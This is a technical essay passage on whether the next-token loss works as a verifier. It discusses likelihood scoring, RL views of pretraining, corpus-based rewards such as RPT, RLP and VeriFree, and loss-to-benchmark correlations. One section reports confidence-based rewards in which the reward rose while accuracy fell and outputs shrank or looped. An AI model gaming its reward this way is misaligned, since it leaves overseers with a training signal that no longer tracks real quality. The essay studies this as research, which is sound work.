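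The "low noise" entry for prediction is true by definition, because any quantity is a perfect measure of itself. By the same reasoning, a thermometer verifies the task of getting the thermometer to read 20 degrees. This is a good reason not to give the middle column too much weight. But predicting a large corpus well is hard, people are bad at it, and a model cannot do it on new text by memorising old text. The loss therefore verifies a real skill, though a different one from the skill named in the right-hand column.

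Andrej Karpathy's account of verifiability gives the same split by a different route. In the November 2025 passage that the software developer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Karpathy treats a task as verifiable to the extent that an AI can "practice" it. He sets three conditions for the environment:

- It is resettable, so that a new attempt can start.
- It is efficient, so that many attempts are possible.
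- It is rewardable, meaning that some automated process can reward any specific attempt.

Predicting text meets all three conditions, since a program can return to any position in the corpus, try again with updated parameters, and compute the loss. The first two are also easy to meet for writing answers, because a program can put the same question to a model thousands of times. But pretraining has no way to score those answers, so it gives the model no practice at writing them, despite extensive practice at predicting text.

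Karpathy says that a verifiable task is "optimizable directly or via reinforcement learning", and reducing a loss by gradient descent is surely direct optimization. But in the same post he puts imitation among the weaker methods left for tasks without a check. Pretraining fits both descriptions, because it directly optimizes the model's predictions and also trains it to imitate writers.

### The model's own probabilities as a judge

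There is an obvious way to turn the loss into a judge of outputs. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it has just written, so a program could let the model write an answer y to a question x and then score the answer by its log-probability:

s(x, y) = ln p(y | x) = Σ ln p(token | x and the tokens of y so far)

This function takes the same inputs as a verifier. It can score the model's own samples, doesn't need a reference answer, and can give high scores to several answers to the same question. If models learn mostly from sensible text, better answers might also be more probable.

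The drawback of this repair is that the new score leaves out the recorded token, which is the only part of the comparison in pretraining that comes from outside the model. As a result, the model's probabilities are used both to produce the answer and to score it.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the classic evidence on whether such a score tracks quality. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. One method was beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at each step and extends the most probable ones. In one example, about scientists who discover a herd of unicorns, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

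| Source of the text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Share of texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| The single most probable token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from the model's full probabilities | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Judging by the perplexities, the repetitive text from beam search was far more probable under the model than what people wrote, so the search had succeeded by the model's own score. This makes it unlikely that the search had merely missed text that was both excellent and highly probable. Each time a phrase recurred, the model also gave a higher probability to its recurring again. With wider beams, which search more thoroughly, the most probable continuation was often no text at all.

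Text sampled directly from the model had the opposite problem. It was less probable than human text and tended to be incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together had too much probability. That fits the asymmetry of log loss, which penalizes a model only slightly for spreading probability over text nobody writes.

A biased coin shows why the most probable text need not resemble ordinary text, even if a model matches the distribution of human writing perfectly. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 100 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that 100 tosses will almost always produce one of them. Similarly, writers rarely choose the most predictable word many times in a row. Holtzman and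 colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, and that training larger models on the same objective would therefore not make their most probable text resemble human writing.

The conjecture is only one explanation of the loops. *MixCE* (2023) reports that there is no agreement on their cause and describes human-like text as having a large but not too large likelihood. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces much of the problem to repetition in the training data. GPT-2 is also a very old model. And since a dull story is different from a wrong answer, likelihood might still be a good way to judge answers to questions that have one right answer.

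Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared the probability of models' answers with their correctness on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across different questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, especially in maths. The main exception was a benchmark of following formatting instructions, where base models' more probable answers were less likely to be correct. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlations between probability and correctness were scattered evenly around zero on every benchmark except the maths one. When they chose an answer by voting, weighting each vote by the answer's probability mostly did worse than counting the votes equally.

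A model's probabilities carry information mainly about which questions are easy for the model, but training methods such as GRPO need a score that separates good and bad answers to the same problem. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of answers to one problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Zenn and Geiping found likelihood unreliable for comparing answers to the same problem. They also found that likelihood tracked correctness more closely where models were more accurate, which is where a verifier is least needed.

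Several groups have used a model's confidence as a reward, and it works at first. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on maths problems and rewarded each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. The model initially matched or beat one trained with an answer key, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned five such rewards, most of them based directly on the model's probabilities. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

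Their analysis of the majority reward shows why. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its most common final answer. If one round of training ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous policy. With β at 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. If 60% of the model's answers name Sydney, training pushes it towards Sydney every time. When He and colleagues trained on 25 maths problems one at a time, using average log-probability as the reward, the model's top answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of them. On the other 22, the model just became surer of what it already preferred.

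These models' failures look a lot like GPT-2's. Optimization produced the same blank and looping texts that beam search did in 2019. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities made answers very short, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding average confidence over the tokens encouraged repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

Code allows a cleaner comparison because unit tests can replace the confidence reward. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of four confidence rewards and, separately, with tests. The model trained on tests solved 15.4% of the problems in a coding benchmark after 100 steps. The best confidence reward briefly reached 16.6% at step 30, but all four levelled off or declined, one of them to 9.3%. Responses from the models trained on confidence shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, compared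 with about 5,300 for the model trained on tests. Confidence rose on both correct and incorrect programs, so it became less useful for judging them as training continued. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports a more extreme case in maths, where the confidence of two small models rose while their accuracy on validation problems fell to zero.

Confidence can still be a useful reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, and training on problems the model mostly got wrong could correct its answers to two problems it had not trained on. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for this kind of reward to be informative: the base model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on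 the task at hand. A developer would need some outside check to know whether the second condition holds. The training experiments used mostly small models, and Jin and colleagues found that size affects how soon and how badly collapse occurs, so the numbers may not apply to the largest models.

Developers can also train a model to use its probabilities to judge its own solutions. In the method of Yang and colleagues, a program reads the log-probability that the model gives to one otherwise unused token at the end of each solution. The model is trained so that this number, after subtracting a constant and rescaling, matches the 1 or 0 that an answer key returned for the solution. Later, when there is no key, the number serves as the model's estimate of whether it was right, and the researchers report that the estimate is quite accurate. But the model learned to make this estimate from an answer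 key, not from next-token prediction.

Whether the next-token loss counts as a verifier therefore depends on what is being verified. It verifies forecasts of recorded text very well, but nothing in pretraining verifies answers. Wei's law held for forecasting text, but it does not explain why so much practice at forecasting also made models good at answering questions.

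## Next-token prediction as reinforcement learning

Pretraining may be a form of reinforcement learning, with the corpus as its verifier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long, and Wu and colleagues make the idea exact with a derivation. The derivation is correct, but the reward it produces is strange. Several research groups have tried rewards that work more like an ordinary check.

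### The loss as a one-token episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose the whole attempt consists of choosing a single token. The model sees a context, samples a token a with probability p(a), and receives a reward r(a). Its expected reward is

J = Σ p(a) r(a)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, move the parameters in the direction that increases J. If the rewards are fixed numbers, that direction is

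∇J = Σ r(a) ∇p(a) = Σ p(a) r(a) ∇ln p(a)

Here ∇ is the gradient, and the second step uses the identity ∇ ln p = ∇p / p. The last expression is an average over tokens sampled from the model, so a program can estimate it by sampling. Updating the model with this estimate makes each sampled token more likely in proportion to its reward.

In pretraining, the program follows the gradient of ln p(x), where x is the recorded token. Let m(a) be 1 if token a matches x and 0 if it does not. Then

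∇ln p(x) = Σ m(a) ∇ln p(a) = Σ p(a) · [m(a)/p(a)] · ∇ln p(a)

The first step only adds terms equal to zero, and the second multiplies and divides by p(a). The result has the form of a policy gradient, with m(a)/p(a) as the reward. Each training step that lowers the next-token loss is therefore also a reinforcement learning step on a one-token episode, where the reward is 1/p(x) for the recorded token x and 0 for any other.

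Suppose the next word in the document is "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.7. A sampled "Canberra" gets a reward of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and a sampled "Sydney" gets zero. If the probability were only 0.01, the model would sample "Canberra" about once in a hundred attempts, but the reward would then be 100. Wrong tokens get no penalty, and Wu and colleagues point out that these tokens lose probability only because probabilities have to add up to one.

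Pretraining never draws these samples, because the program already has the recorded token and can compute the average exactly. This is a big practical advantage. A learner that had to find Canberra by sampling would get no signal from 99 of its 100 attempts, whereas pretraining raises Canberra's probability the first time the sentence comes up, even if the model would almost never have produced the word on its own.

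### Why this reward is not a score

The formula does contain a check, since m(a) tests whether the model's token a matches the recorded token x. But the model passes this check with probability p(x) and then receives a reward of 1/p(x), so its expected reward is 1 whether p(x) is 0.01, 0.7, 0.99 or any other nonzero probability. A plot of average reward during pretraining would therefore stay flat while the model went from gibberish to fluent prose.

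The gradient is still useful because the derivation freezes the reward while computing each update. With the reward frozen at 1.43, increasing Canberra's probability from 0.7 to 0.71 would raise the expected reward above 1. But after the update the reward falls to 1.41, and the expected reward is 1 again. The update does increase ln p(x), the log-probability of the recorded token. The identity therefore means that the two procedures move the parameters in the same direction at each step, but not that the loss is a reward the model can accumulate.

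The reward also depends on which model chose the word, whereas a verifier's score depends only on the output. Choosing "Canberra" gives one model a reward of 1.43 and another, which assigned the word a lower probability, a reward of 100.

Under teacher forcing, each episode is one token long, because the model's choice never changes what it sees next. A chess program's move, by contrast, changes the position it has to play from. Exact matching would also be impractical over longer episodes. A model that gave every token in a 100-token passage a probability of one half would reproduce the passage in fewer than one in 10^30 attempts.

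### Rewarding plain matches

One fix is to drop the 1/p and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward works like an ordinary answer key, and its expected value is p(x), which a model can increase and a developer can plot. But it has a different optimum from the loss. In the invented corpus where 70% of the sentences have Canberra and 30% have Sydney, a model that outputs Canberra with probability p, and Sydney otherwise, matches the text 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) of the time.

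| Probability given to Canberra | Expected share of matches | Expected log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 58% | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 69.6% | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | 70% | Infinite |

The model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share in the text has the lowest loss, but its answers match the text only 58% of the time. Always answering Canberra raises the match rate to 70%, the highest possible, but makes the loss infinite. The match reward is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believes the odds are 70 to 30 gets the highest expected reward by claiming to be certain of the likelier answer.

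Turning the loss into a checker therefore trains the model to always give the most common continuation, instead of matching how often people write each one. In this example the most common answer is also the true one, but if 70% of the sentences said Sydney, the match reward would train the model to say Sydney every time, while log loss would train it to give Canberra a 30% probability. Always choosing the most probable token also made GPT-2 get stuck in loops in most of its texts, so a pure match reward looks like a poor way to train a model to write.

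The match reward also gives a weaker training signal on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Its gradient for a recorded token is p(x)∇ln p(x), which is the pretraining gradient multiplied by p(x). At a probability of 0.7 the gradient is 70% as large as in pretraining, and at 0.01 it is 1% as large, so a model must already predict fairly well to learn much from this reward.

### Precision against diversity

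Wu and colleagues used their derivation to ask whether 1/p is the best reward for a model that will later go through reinforcement learning. They replaced the reward for the recorded token with

r = (1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary loss. When the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, a β of −0.25 raises the reward from 1.43 to 1.62, and a β of 0.5 lowers it to 1.22. Other runs changed the reward for wrong tokens instead. One subtracted 0.1 for a wrong token outside the model's top 100, and another added 0.1 for a wrong token inside the top 100.

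Models of five sizes, from 1 to 20 billion parameters, were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Three of them were then trained on another 100 billion tokens with more reasoning material, followed by RLVR on maths problems. On the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, a β of −0.25, which concentrates probability, beat a β of 0.5 on average accuracy, majority voting and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right. This contradicts the common intuition that a model with spread-out probabilities is a better starting point for reinforcement learning because exploration needs variety. Penalising unlikely wrong tokens also helped, most clearly on the 10-billion-parameter model. The models trained with a β of 0.5 lost their extra variety early in reinforcement learning, and their answers became much shorter.

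The result makes sense if useful variety means variety among sensible continuations. As discussed earlier, spreading some probability over text that nobody writes raises a model's log loss very little, but it can make the model's generations much worse. If a model had even a 0.1% chance of a ruinous token at each step, fewer than 1% of its 5,000-token solutions would avoid one.

These results don't show that fidelity is a bad target. All the versions reached similarly low perplexities, so their predictions differed only modestly. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss had the highest benchmark average after pretraining, at 31.55, against 31.41 for a β of −0.25 and 31.08 for a β of 0.5. Wu and colleagues report that the advantage of precision grows with model size, but they tried only one positive and one negative value of β, and their reinforcement learning covered only maths.

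### Using the corpus as an answer key

Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), by Dong and colleagues, goes further and uses a match reward. At a chosen position in a text, the model writes a chain of reasoning about what might come next, then predicts one or more tokens. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. If the text continues "Canberra, which", both "Canberra" and "Canberra," earn 1. "Sydney" earns 0, and so does "the city of Canberra", although it would be true. The researchers also tried scoring only the first token and giving partial credit for wrong predictions, and got similar results.

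In RPT, unlike ordinary pretraining, the model generates reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens, before the program scores its prediction. Because the reward depends on what the model produced, it can strengthen ways of thinking that don't appear in the corpus, although the final prediction still has to match the document.

Despite its name, "Reinforcement Pre-Training" did not train a model from scratch. It started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. The text consisted of 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. Since many tokens are easy to guess without reasoning, the experiment used a smaller model to select the positions where that model's probabilities were most spread out. The main run had 1,000 steps, each with 256 positions and eight attempts per position, or about two million attempts in total. Ordinary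 pretraining scores one prediction per token, so it gets as many scored predictions from two million tokens of text, a tiny fraction of a modern corpus.

Dong and colleagues tested the result on 200 held-out problems, at three levels of difficulty that they defined by how uncertain the starting model was.

| Share of next tokens guessed correctly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
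| Starting model, prediction after reasoning | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT model, prediction after reasoning | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

RPT should be compared with direct prediction, which it beat by three to four points. This made it about as accurate as a model of the same family more than twice its size. The starting model's very low accuracy after reasoning mainly reflects how unfamiliar the task was, and rewording the instructions doubled its accuracy in a separate test. The table also reports matches rather than losses. As the Canberra example shows, a model can match more often while its loss gets much worse, so higher accuracy is not evidence of higher fidelity.

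The researchers then gave three models RLVR on 256 questions and tested them on another 200.

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Starting model, then ordinary next-token training on the same text | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Starting model, then RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 |

RPT gives the best result, but it had nearly all of its lead before RLVR, which added 2.0 points to the RPT model and 1.5 to the starting model. With 200 questions, chance could easily shift each score by a few points. The collapse in the middle row is weaker evidence against next-token prediction than it looks, because the corpus contained short written solutions, and training a reasoning model on those alone probably taught it to stop reasoning at length. The RPT model also scored higher than the starting model on broader tests, with 71.1 against 68.9 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across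 many subjects, and 39.0 against 36.1 on the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested one model size, on mostly mathematical text, with a model that could already reason. Their results are evidence that a corpus can supply usable reference answers for training a capable model, but they provide little evidence about whether rewarding matches with the corpus could produce such a model.

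Exact matching also penalizes predictions that express the right thought in different words. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (RLPT), Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models predict a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. A second language model judged whether the prediction meant the same as the real text. The first version required the prediction to match exactly one sentence in meaning, which worked badly because some sentences hold a single formula and others the full solution to a subproblem. The models often wrote several sentences' worth at once and got no credit. The final version accepts any prediction that agrees in meaning with the beginning of the real continuation.

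This reward can credit a paraphrase, but it relies on a learned judge that makes errors, and a sensible sentence that makes a different point from the author's still earns 0. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) also relaxes the matching requirement, but without a separate judge. It rewards a multi-token continuation according to how closely the model's internal states resemble those that the recorded continuation produces.

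Li and colleagues first trained base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, then applied RLPT. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RLPT raised the MMLU-Pro score from 59.7 to 64.8. It also raised accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, from 20.6 to 27.2 on the 2024 problems and from 21.9 to 27.2 on the 2025 problems. RLVR alone, which trains against a real answer key, got almost the same AIME results, 27.6 and 27.7. Doing both gave 29.9 and 29.0, so RLPT added about six points on its own but only about two on top of RLVR. The gains also varied across models. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 16.7 to 28.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but did not improve on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The paper has no run that trains on the same text with the ordinary loss, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from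 the reinforcement learning and how much from the text.

### Rewarding reasoning that improves the forecast

The method of Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, looks almost the same as RPT from the outside. The model again reads a context and writes a chain of reasoning before the next token. But it never commits to a guess. The program measures the probability that the model gives the recorded token with the reasoning in view, and compares it with the probability from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that has not seen any reasoning:

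reward = ln p(recorded token, given context and reasoning) − ln p̄(recorded token, given context)

Suppose the older copy gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, and a chain of reasoning changes the model's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. If the document says Canberra, the reward is ln(0.9/0.7), or 0.25. If it says Sydney, the reward is ln(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. Over a corpus where 70% of documents say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, the average reward is −0.15, so training would discourage this reasoning even though it led towards the truth. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected reward equals the amount by which the reasoning lowers the log loss.

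RPT's reward would instead encourage the same reasoning, because moving from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the expected share of matches from 58% to 66%. RLP keeps the optimum of pretraining, where the model's probabilities match the true ones, but under RPT the optimum is to always predict the most common next token.

On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the average over maths and science benchmarks was 30.3 before any extra training, 30.9 after continued next-token training on a billion tokens, and 36.0 after RLP on the same tokens. Post-training narrowed RLP's lead, with final averages of 39.3, 39.9 and 42.5. RLP uses far more computation per token of text because it generates long chains of reasoning. A run that gave both methods the same computation controls for this better than anything in the other two papers. In that run, next-token training went through 6 billion tokens and reached 38.0,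 while RLP went through 170 million and reached 43.4.

The largest reported gain was on a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where RLP raised the average score from 42.8 to 61.3. But after identical post-training, the model scored 68.1 with RLP and 65.3 without it. The drop in the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8 suggests that much of the original difference lay in how well each model handled the format of the questions, which post-training teaches anyway. The score on one competition benchmark, AMC23, fell from 70.6 to 57.2 after RLP and recovered only with post-training. The reward is available at every position in ordinary text, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues say, but they applied it to one randomly chosen token per document.

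They also compared RLP directly with RPT on the small Qwen3 model. With matched computation, RLP averaged 42.9 and RPT 35.7. When both trained on the same number of input tokens, the averages were closer, at 43.4 for RLP and 41.7 for RPT. RPT was designed for models that could already reason, so a small base model was a difficult test for it.

### "Verifiable" and "verifier-free"

Dong and colleagues call RPT's reward verifiable. *LoopRPT* (2026) uses the same term and adapts the method to models that repeat internal computation instead of writing out their reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call RLP's reward verifier-free. RPT and RLP both compute the reward by comparing a model's predictions with the next token of a document, so it seems that at most one of these labels can be correct.

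One real difference between RPT and RLP is that RPT scores the model's output with a fixed rule, so anyone who applies the rule to the same prediction gets the same score. In RLP, the model produces a forecast, and the reward depends on the model's probabilities before and after the reasoning, so the same chain of reasoning can earn different rewards with different models. By the definition used so far, only RPT has a verifier for the task of predicting how a document continues.

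The remaining differences are in terminology. In the RLP paper, "verifier-free" means that nobody has to build a separate checker for each subject, which is equally true of RPT. Both methods need the recorded token, and neither reward measures whether that token is true.

A family of post-training methods shows how little one can tell about an objective from its label. These methods are for questions that have a reference answer but no reliable program for comparing answers, as is common in law or biology. The model writes its reasoning, the training program inserts the reference answer after it, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to that answer. *DARL* (2026), a later method that aims to encourage diverse answers, describes this as the model's confidence in the reference answer. This reward differs from the confidence rewards that collapsed in the experiments on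 maths and code, which scored whatever answer the model had written. Here the answer comes from outside the model, so the model cannot earn a high reward merely by becoming surer of its own mistakes.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced one such method, VeriFree, and showed that it has the same objective as a verifier under one condition. Let z be the reasoning, y the model's answer and y* the reference. An exact-match verifier pays 1 if y equals y* and 0 otherwise, so for a given chain of reasoning its expected reward is

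Σ p(y | question, z) · [1 if y = y*, else 0] = p(y* | question, z)

The right-hand side is VeriFree's reward. A verifier-based method samples an answer and checks it, whereas VeriFree computes the probability that the model's answer would pass. This removes one source of randomness, which makes the updates less noisy. The equality holds only if a single string counts as correct. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of "8/5" and "1.6", a good verifier gives either answer a reward of 1, but VeriFree's reward, with "8/5" as the reference, is 0.5.

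VeriFree therefore has the same optimum as RPT. The table shows the three rewards when 70% of the answers in a corpus or reference set are Canberra and 30% are Sydney.

| Method | What earns the reward | Its developers' term | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | A prediction that matches the text | Verifiable | Always Canberra |
| VeriFree | The probability of the reference answer | Verifier-free | Always Canberra |
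| RLP | A gain in the log-probability of the recorded token | Verifier-free | Canberra 70%, Sydney 30% |

Rewarding the probability of the recorded answer amounts to checking samples against it, while rewarding the log-probability amounts to scoring a forecast. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier methods based on log-probability had consistently done worse than verifier-based training. They suggest this is because the log-probability methods they examined teach the model to ignore its own reasoning. If a chain of reasoning ends with "7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, these methods still push the model at full strength to answer 6. VeriFree protects the link between reasoning and answer by multiplying that push by the probability of 6 given the reasoning, which is small in this case. This probability is the same factor p that separated the match reward from the pretraining loss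 and slowed learning from surprising text.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 33.3 on MMLU-Pro. It scored 47.0 after training with a language model as verifier, and 46.9 after training with VeriFree, which has no separate verifier. Removing the verifier barely lowered the score, at least when the training data included a reference answer for every question.

Longer reference answers are a problem for VeriFree because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected synonym can make it very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer. If the first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times as large, but the average only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. *RLPR* uses the average and subtracts the score that the reference answer gets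 without any reasoning, much as RLP does. This makes the reward steadier, though it no longer equals the chance of passing an exact check.

Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 questions outside maths. Their method, RLPR, averaged 53.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for rule-based checking, 52.0 for a method with a trained verifier, and 49.4 for VeriFree. Rule-based checking presumably scored lower because rules handle free-form answers badly. VeriFree did noticeably worse here than in its developers' tests, as RPT did in the tests by RLP's developers. Each group found its own method best, so the rankings are less reliable than the broader finding that a reference answer can guide reinforcement learning without a separate judge.

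### Does the answer key beat the ordinary loss?

If next-token loss succeeds because it is a weak kind of verification, using the corpus as a proper answer key ought to work better. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* They used a Qwen3 base model with 30 billion parameters and two sets of maths text. One was 421,000 short solutions from an online forum, like those RPT used. The other was 152,000 long chains of reasoning written by another model, all with correct final answers. They trained on these in five ways, then applied the same RLVR to every resulting model.

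| Training before RLVR | Average on six maths benchmarks after RLVR |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss on the long reasoning only | 59.0 |
| The same, then RPT-style rewards on the short solutions | 64.2 |
| The same, then RLPT-style rewards on the short solutions | 63.6 |
| Next-token loss on the short solutions, then on the long reasoning | 51.7 |
| Next-token loss on both kinds of text, mixed together | 67.4 |

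Training on the short solutions helped under both reward methods, since both models beat the one trained without them. The ordinary next-token loss produced a larger gain, but only when the two kinds of text were mixed, and it needed less than a sixtieth of the computation. The fourth row helps explain why RPT had looked so good against next-token training. The order and mixture of the data made a difference of nearly 16 points, larger than any difference between the loss and the rewards.

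Before RLVR, the mixed model averaged 27.5 over nine benchmarks, around 20 points below the others, because it sometimes skipped its reasoning or gave answers in an inconsistent format. RLVR quickly fixed the format, and the model went from last place to first, with an average of 61.1.

Tang and colleagues also found that the RPT-style model's accuracy at hard positions rose from 29% to 55% during training, but that it could guess about 48% of the same tokens without any reasoning. Its chains of reasoning shrank into a few short templates that completed the nearby text. When the researchers changed the training to prevent this, the final results got slightly worse. In case the method had suffered only from seeing fewer tokens, they added RPT-style training to the mixed model, but that did not help either.

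The study covers only maths training, tries a single ratio of short to long text, and leaves out RLP, the method that keeps the log loss as its target. The winning model also relied on verification, because a check had filtered its long reasoning data and RLVR came afterwards. The narrower result still counts against the view that pretraining succeeds because of a hidden verifier. The model learned more from the same human-written solutions when it predicted them as text than when they served as an answer key. Prediction also takes less compute, and *REER-PT* (2026) responds to this difference by adding reasoning to the corpus in advance and then training with the standard next-token loss.

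## How well lower loss predicts better performance

Pretraining never checks answers, but its loss could substitute for such a check if models with lower loss reliably gave better answers. Developers already rely on something like this when they compare models by loss, since performance across many tasks is hard to measure.

### The chain from loss to accuracy

Researchers usually predict benchmark scores in two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach. They fit one curve that relates training computation to loss and a second that relates loss to the score. The second curve relies on two implicit assumptions. A lower average loss has to mean that the model gives right answers a higher probability, and a higher probability has to mean that it gets more questions right.

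The first assumption can fail because the loss is averaged over every token of the validation text, and few of those tokens have much to do with any given task. A model can lower its average loss by predicting sports reports better without getting better at algebra. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging obscures useful information in the losses on individual tokens. One alternative is to measure the loss on the benchmark's own questions, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* does. This leaves fewer steps between the loss and benchmark performance, but if the text includes the correct answers, the loss depends on an answer key.

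The second assumption can fail because a multiple-choice test usually counts only the option the model rates most probable. Suppose that training raises the probability of the right answer, Canberra, from 0.34 to 0.45 and that of Sydney from 0.33 to 0.50, while lowering the probability of other cities. The loss on the right answer falls from 1.08 to 0.80 nats, but the model's top answer is now wrong. The probability of the right answer can also rise for a long time without changing the score, until it exceeds that of every other option and the score jumps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that counting only the top option weakens the relationship between loss and score, which makes the abilities of the largest models hard to predict.

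Scores can also exaggerate what a model has learned. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. The first measure was how often a model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one in the corpus. The second was how much probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for all the solutions the error generator could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in the text would score 50% on the second measure.

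| Parameters | Correct solution preferred to the recorded error | Correct solution's share of probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% |

The pairwise score is high at every model size because the models divide their probability among many wrong solutions, which leaves each one less likely than the correct solution. Between the last two sizes, the correct solution's share of the probability rose by 15 points while the pairwise score fell slightly.

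### Where the loss does track performance

Despite these weak links, the relationship is often strong. The best-known evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks. The title refers to compression because a model with a lower loss can compress text into fewer bits. The researchers measured losses in bits per character and gave every model the same amount of context. To reduce the chance that the models had already trained on the text used to measure loss, they chose text from June to October 2023: web pages for general knowledge, GitHub code for programming and mathematics papers for maths.

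The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean the points lie exactly on a falling line. A straight line predicted average scores from average loss with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. This is strong evidence that lower loss goes with better performance, because the models came from different organizations and differed in size, architecture and training data. But the error is too large for loss to distinguish two versions of a model whose scores differ by one point.

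The result also depended on choosing suitable text. When Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with losses on general web pages, the correlation was much weaker. They also excluded the Qwen models from the maths fit, because those models scored above the line and their pretraining data seemed to include benchmark problems, possibly including test questions. The benchmark scores were probably inflated, which would make loss on fresh text the more accurate measure. Still, excluding models that lie off the line makes the correlation look stronger.

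Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with several newer code models and found no clear correlation. One problem was that base models often failed to return usable code. On one Python benchmark, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 empty responses. The researchers briefly trained each model on up to 4,995 examples in the right format, which reduced that number to one. They then used a broader set of benchmarks in several programming languages and found a correlation of −0.956 between the loss and the logarithm of the score.

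The relationship reappeared, but as a logarithmic curve instead of a line. Xuyang and colleagues had also changed the benchmarks and the validation text, and they chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so it is hard to tell how much the formatting alone contributed. Still, a base model's loss is a poor predictor of whether it will present its answers in a form that a checker accepts.

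Loss predicts performance best when models share the same training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters, repeating the same text in some runs and adding paraphrases in others. On every task, performance plotted against loss fell on a single monotonic curve for all the runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues call this pattern the "perplexity-capability correspondence" in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal losses have equal capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, even when their size, architecture or tokenizer differs.

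Predictions of task accuracy improve when researchers use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier accuracy on the task. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for conventional S-shaped curves. However, measuring the earlier accuracy required an answer key.

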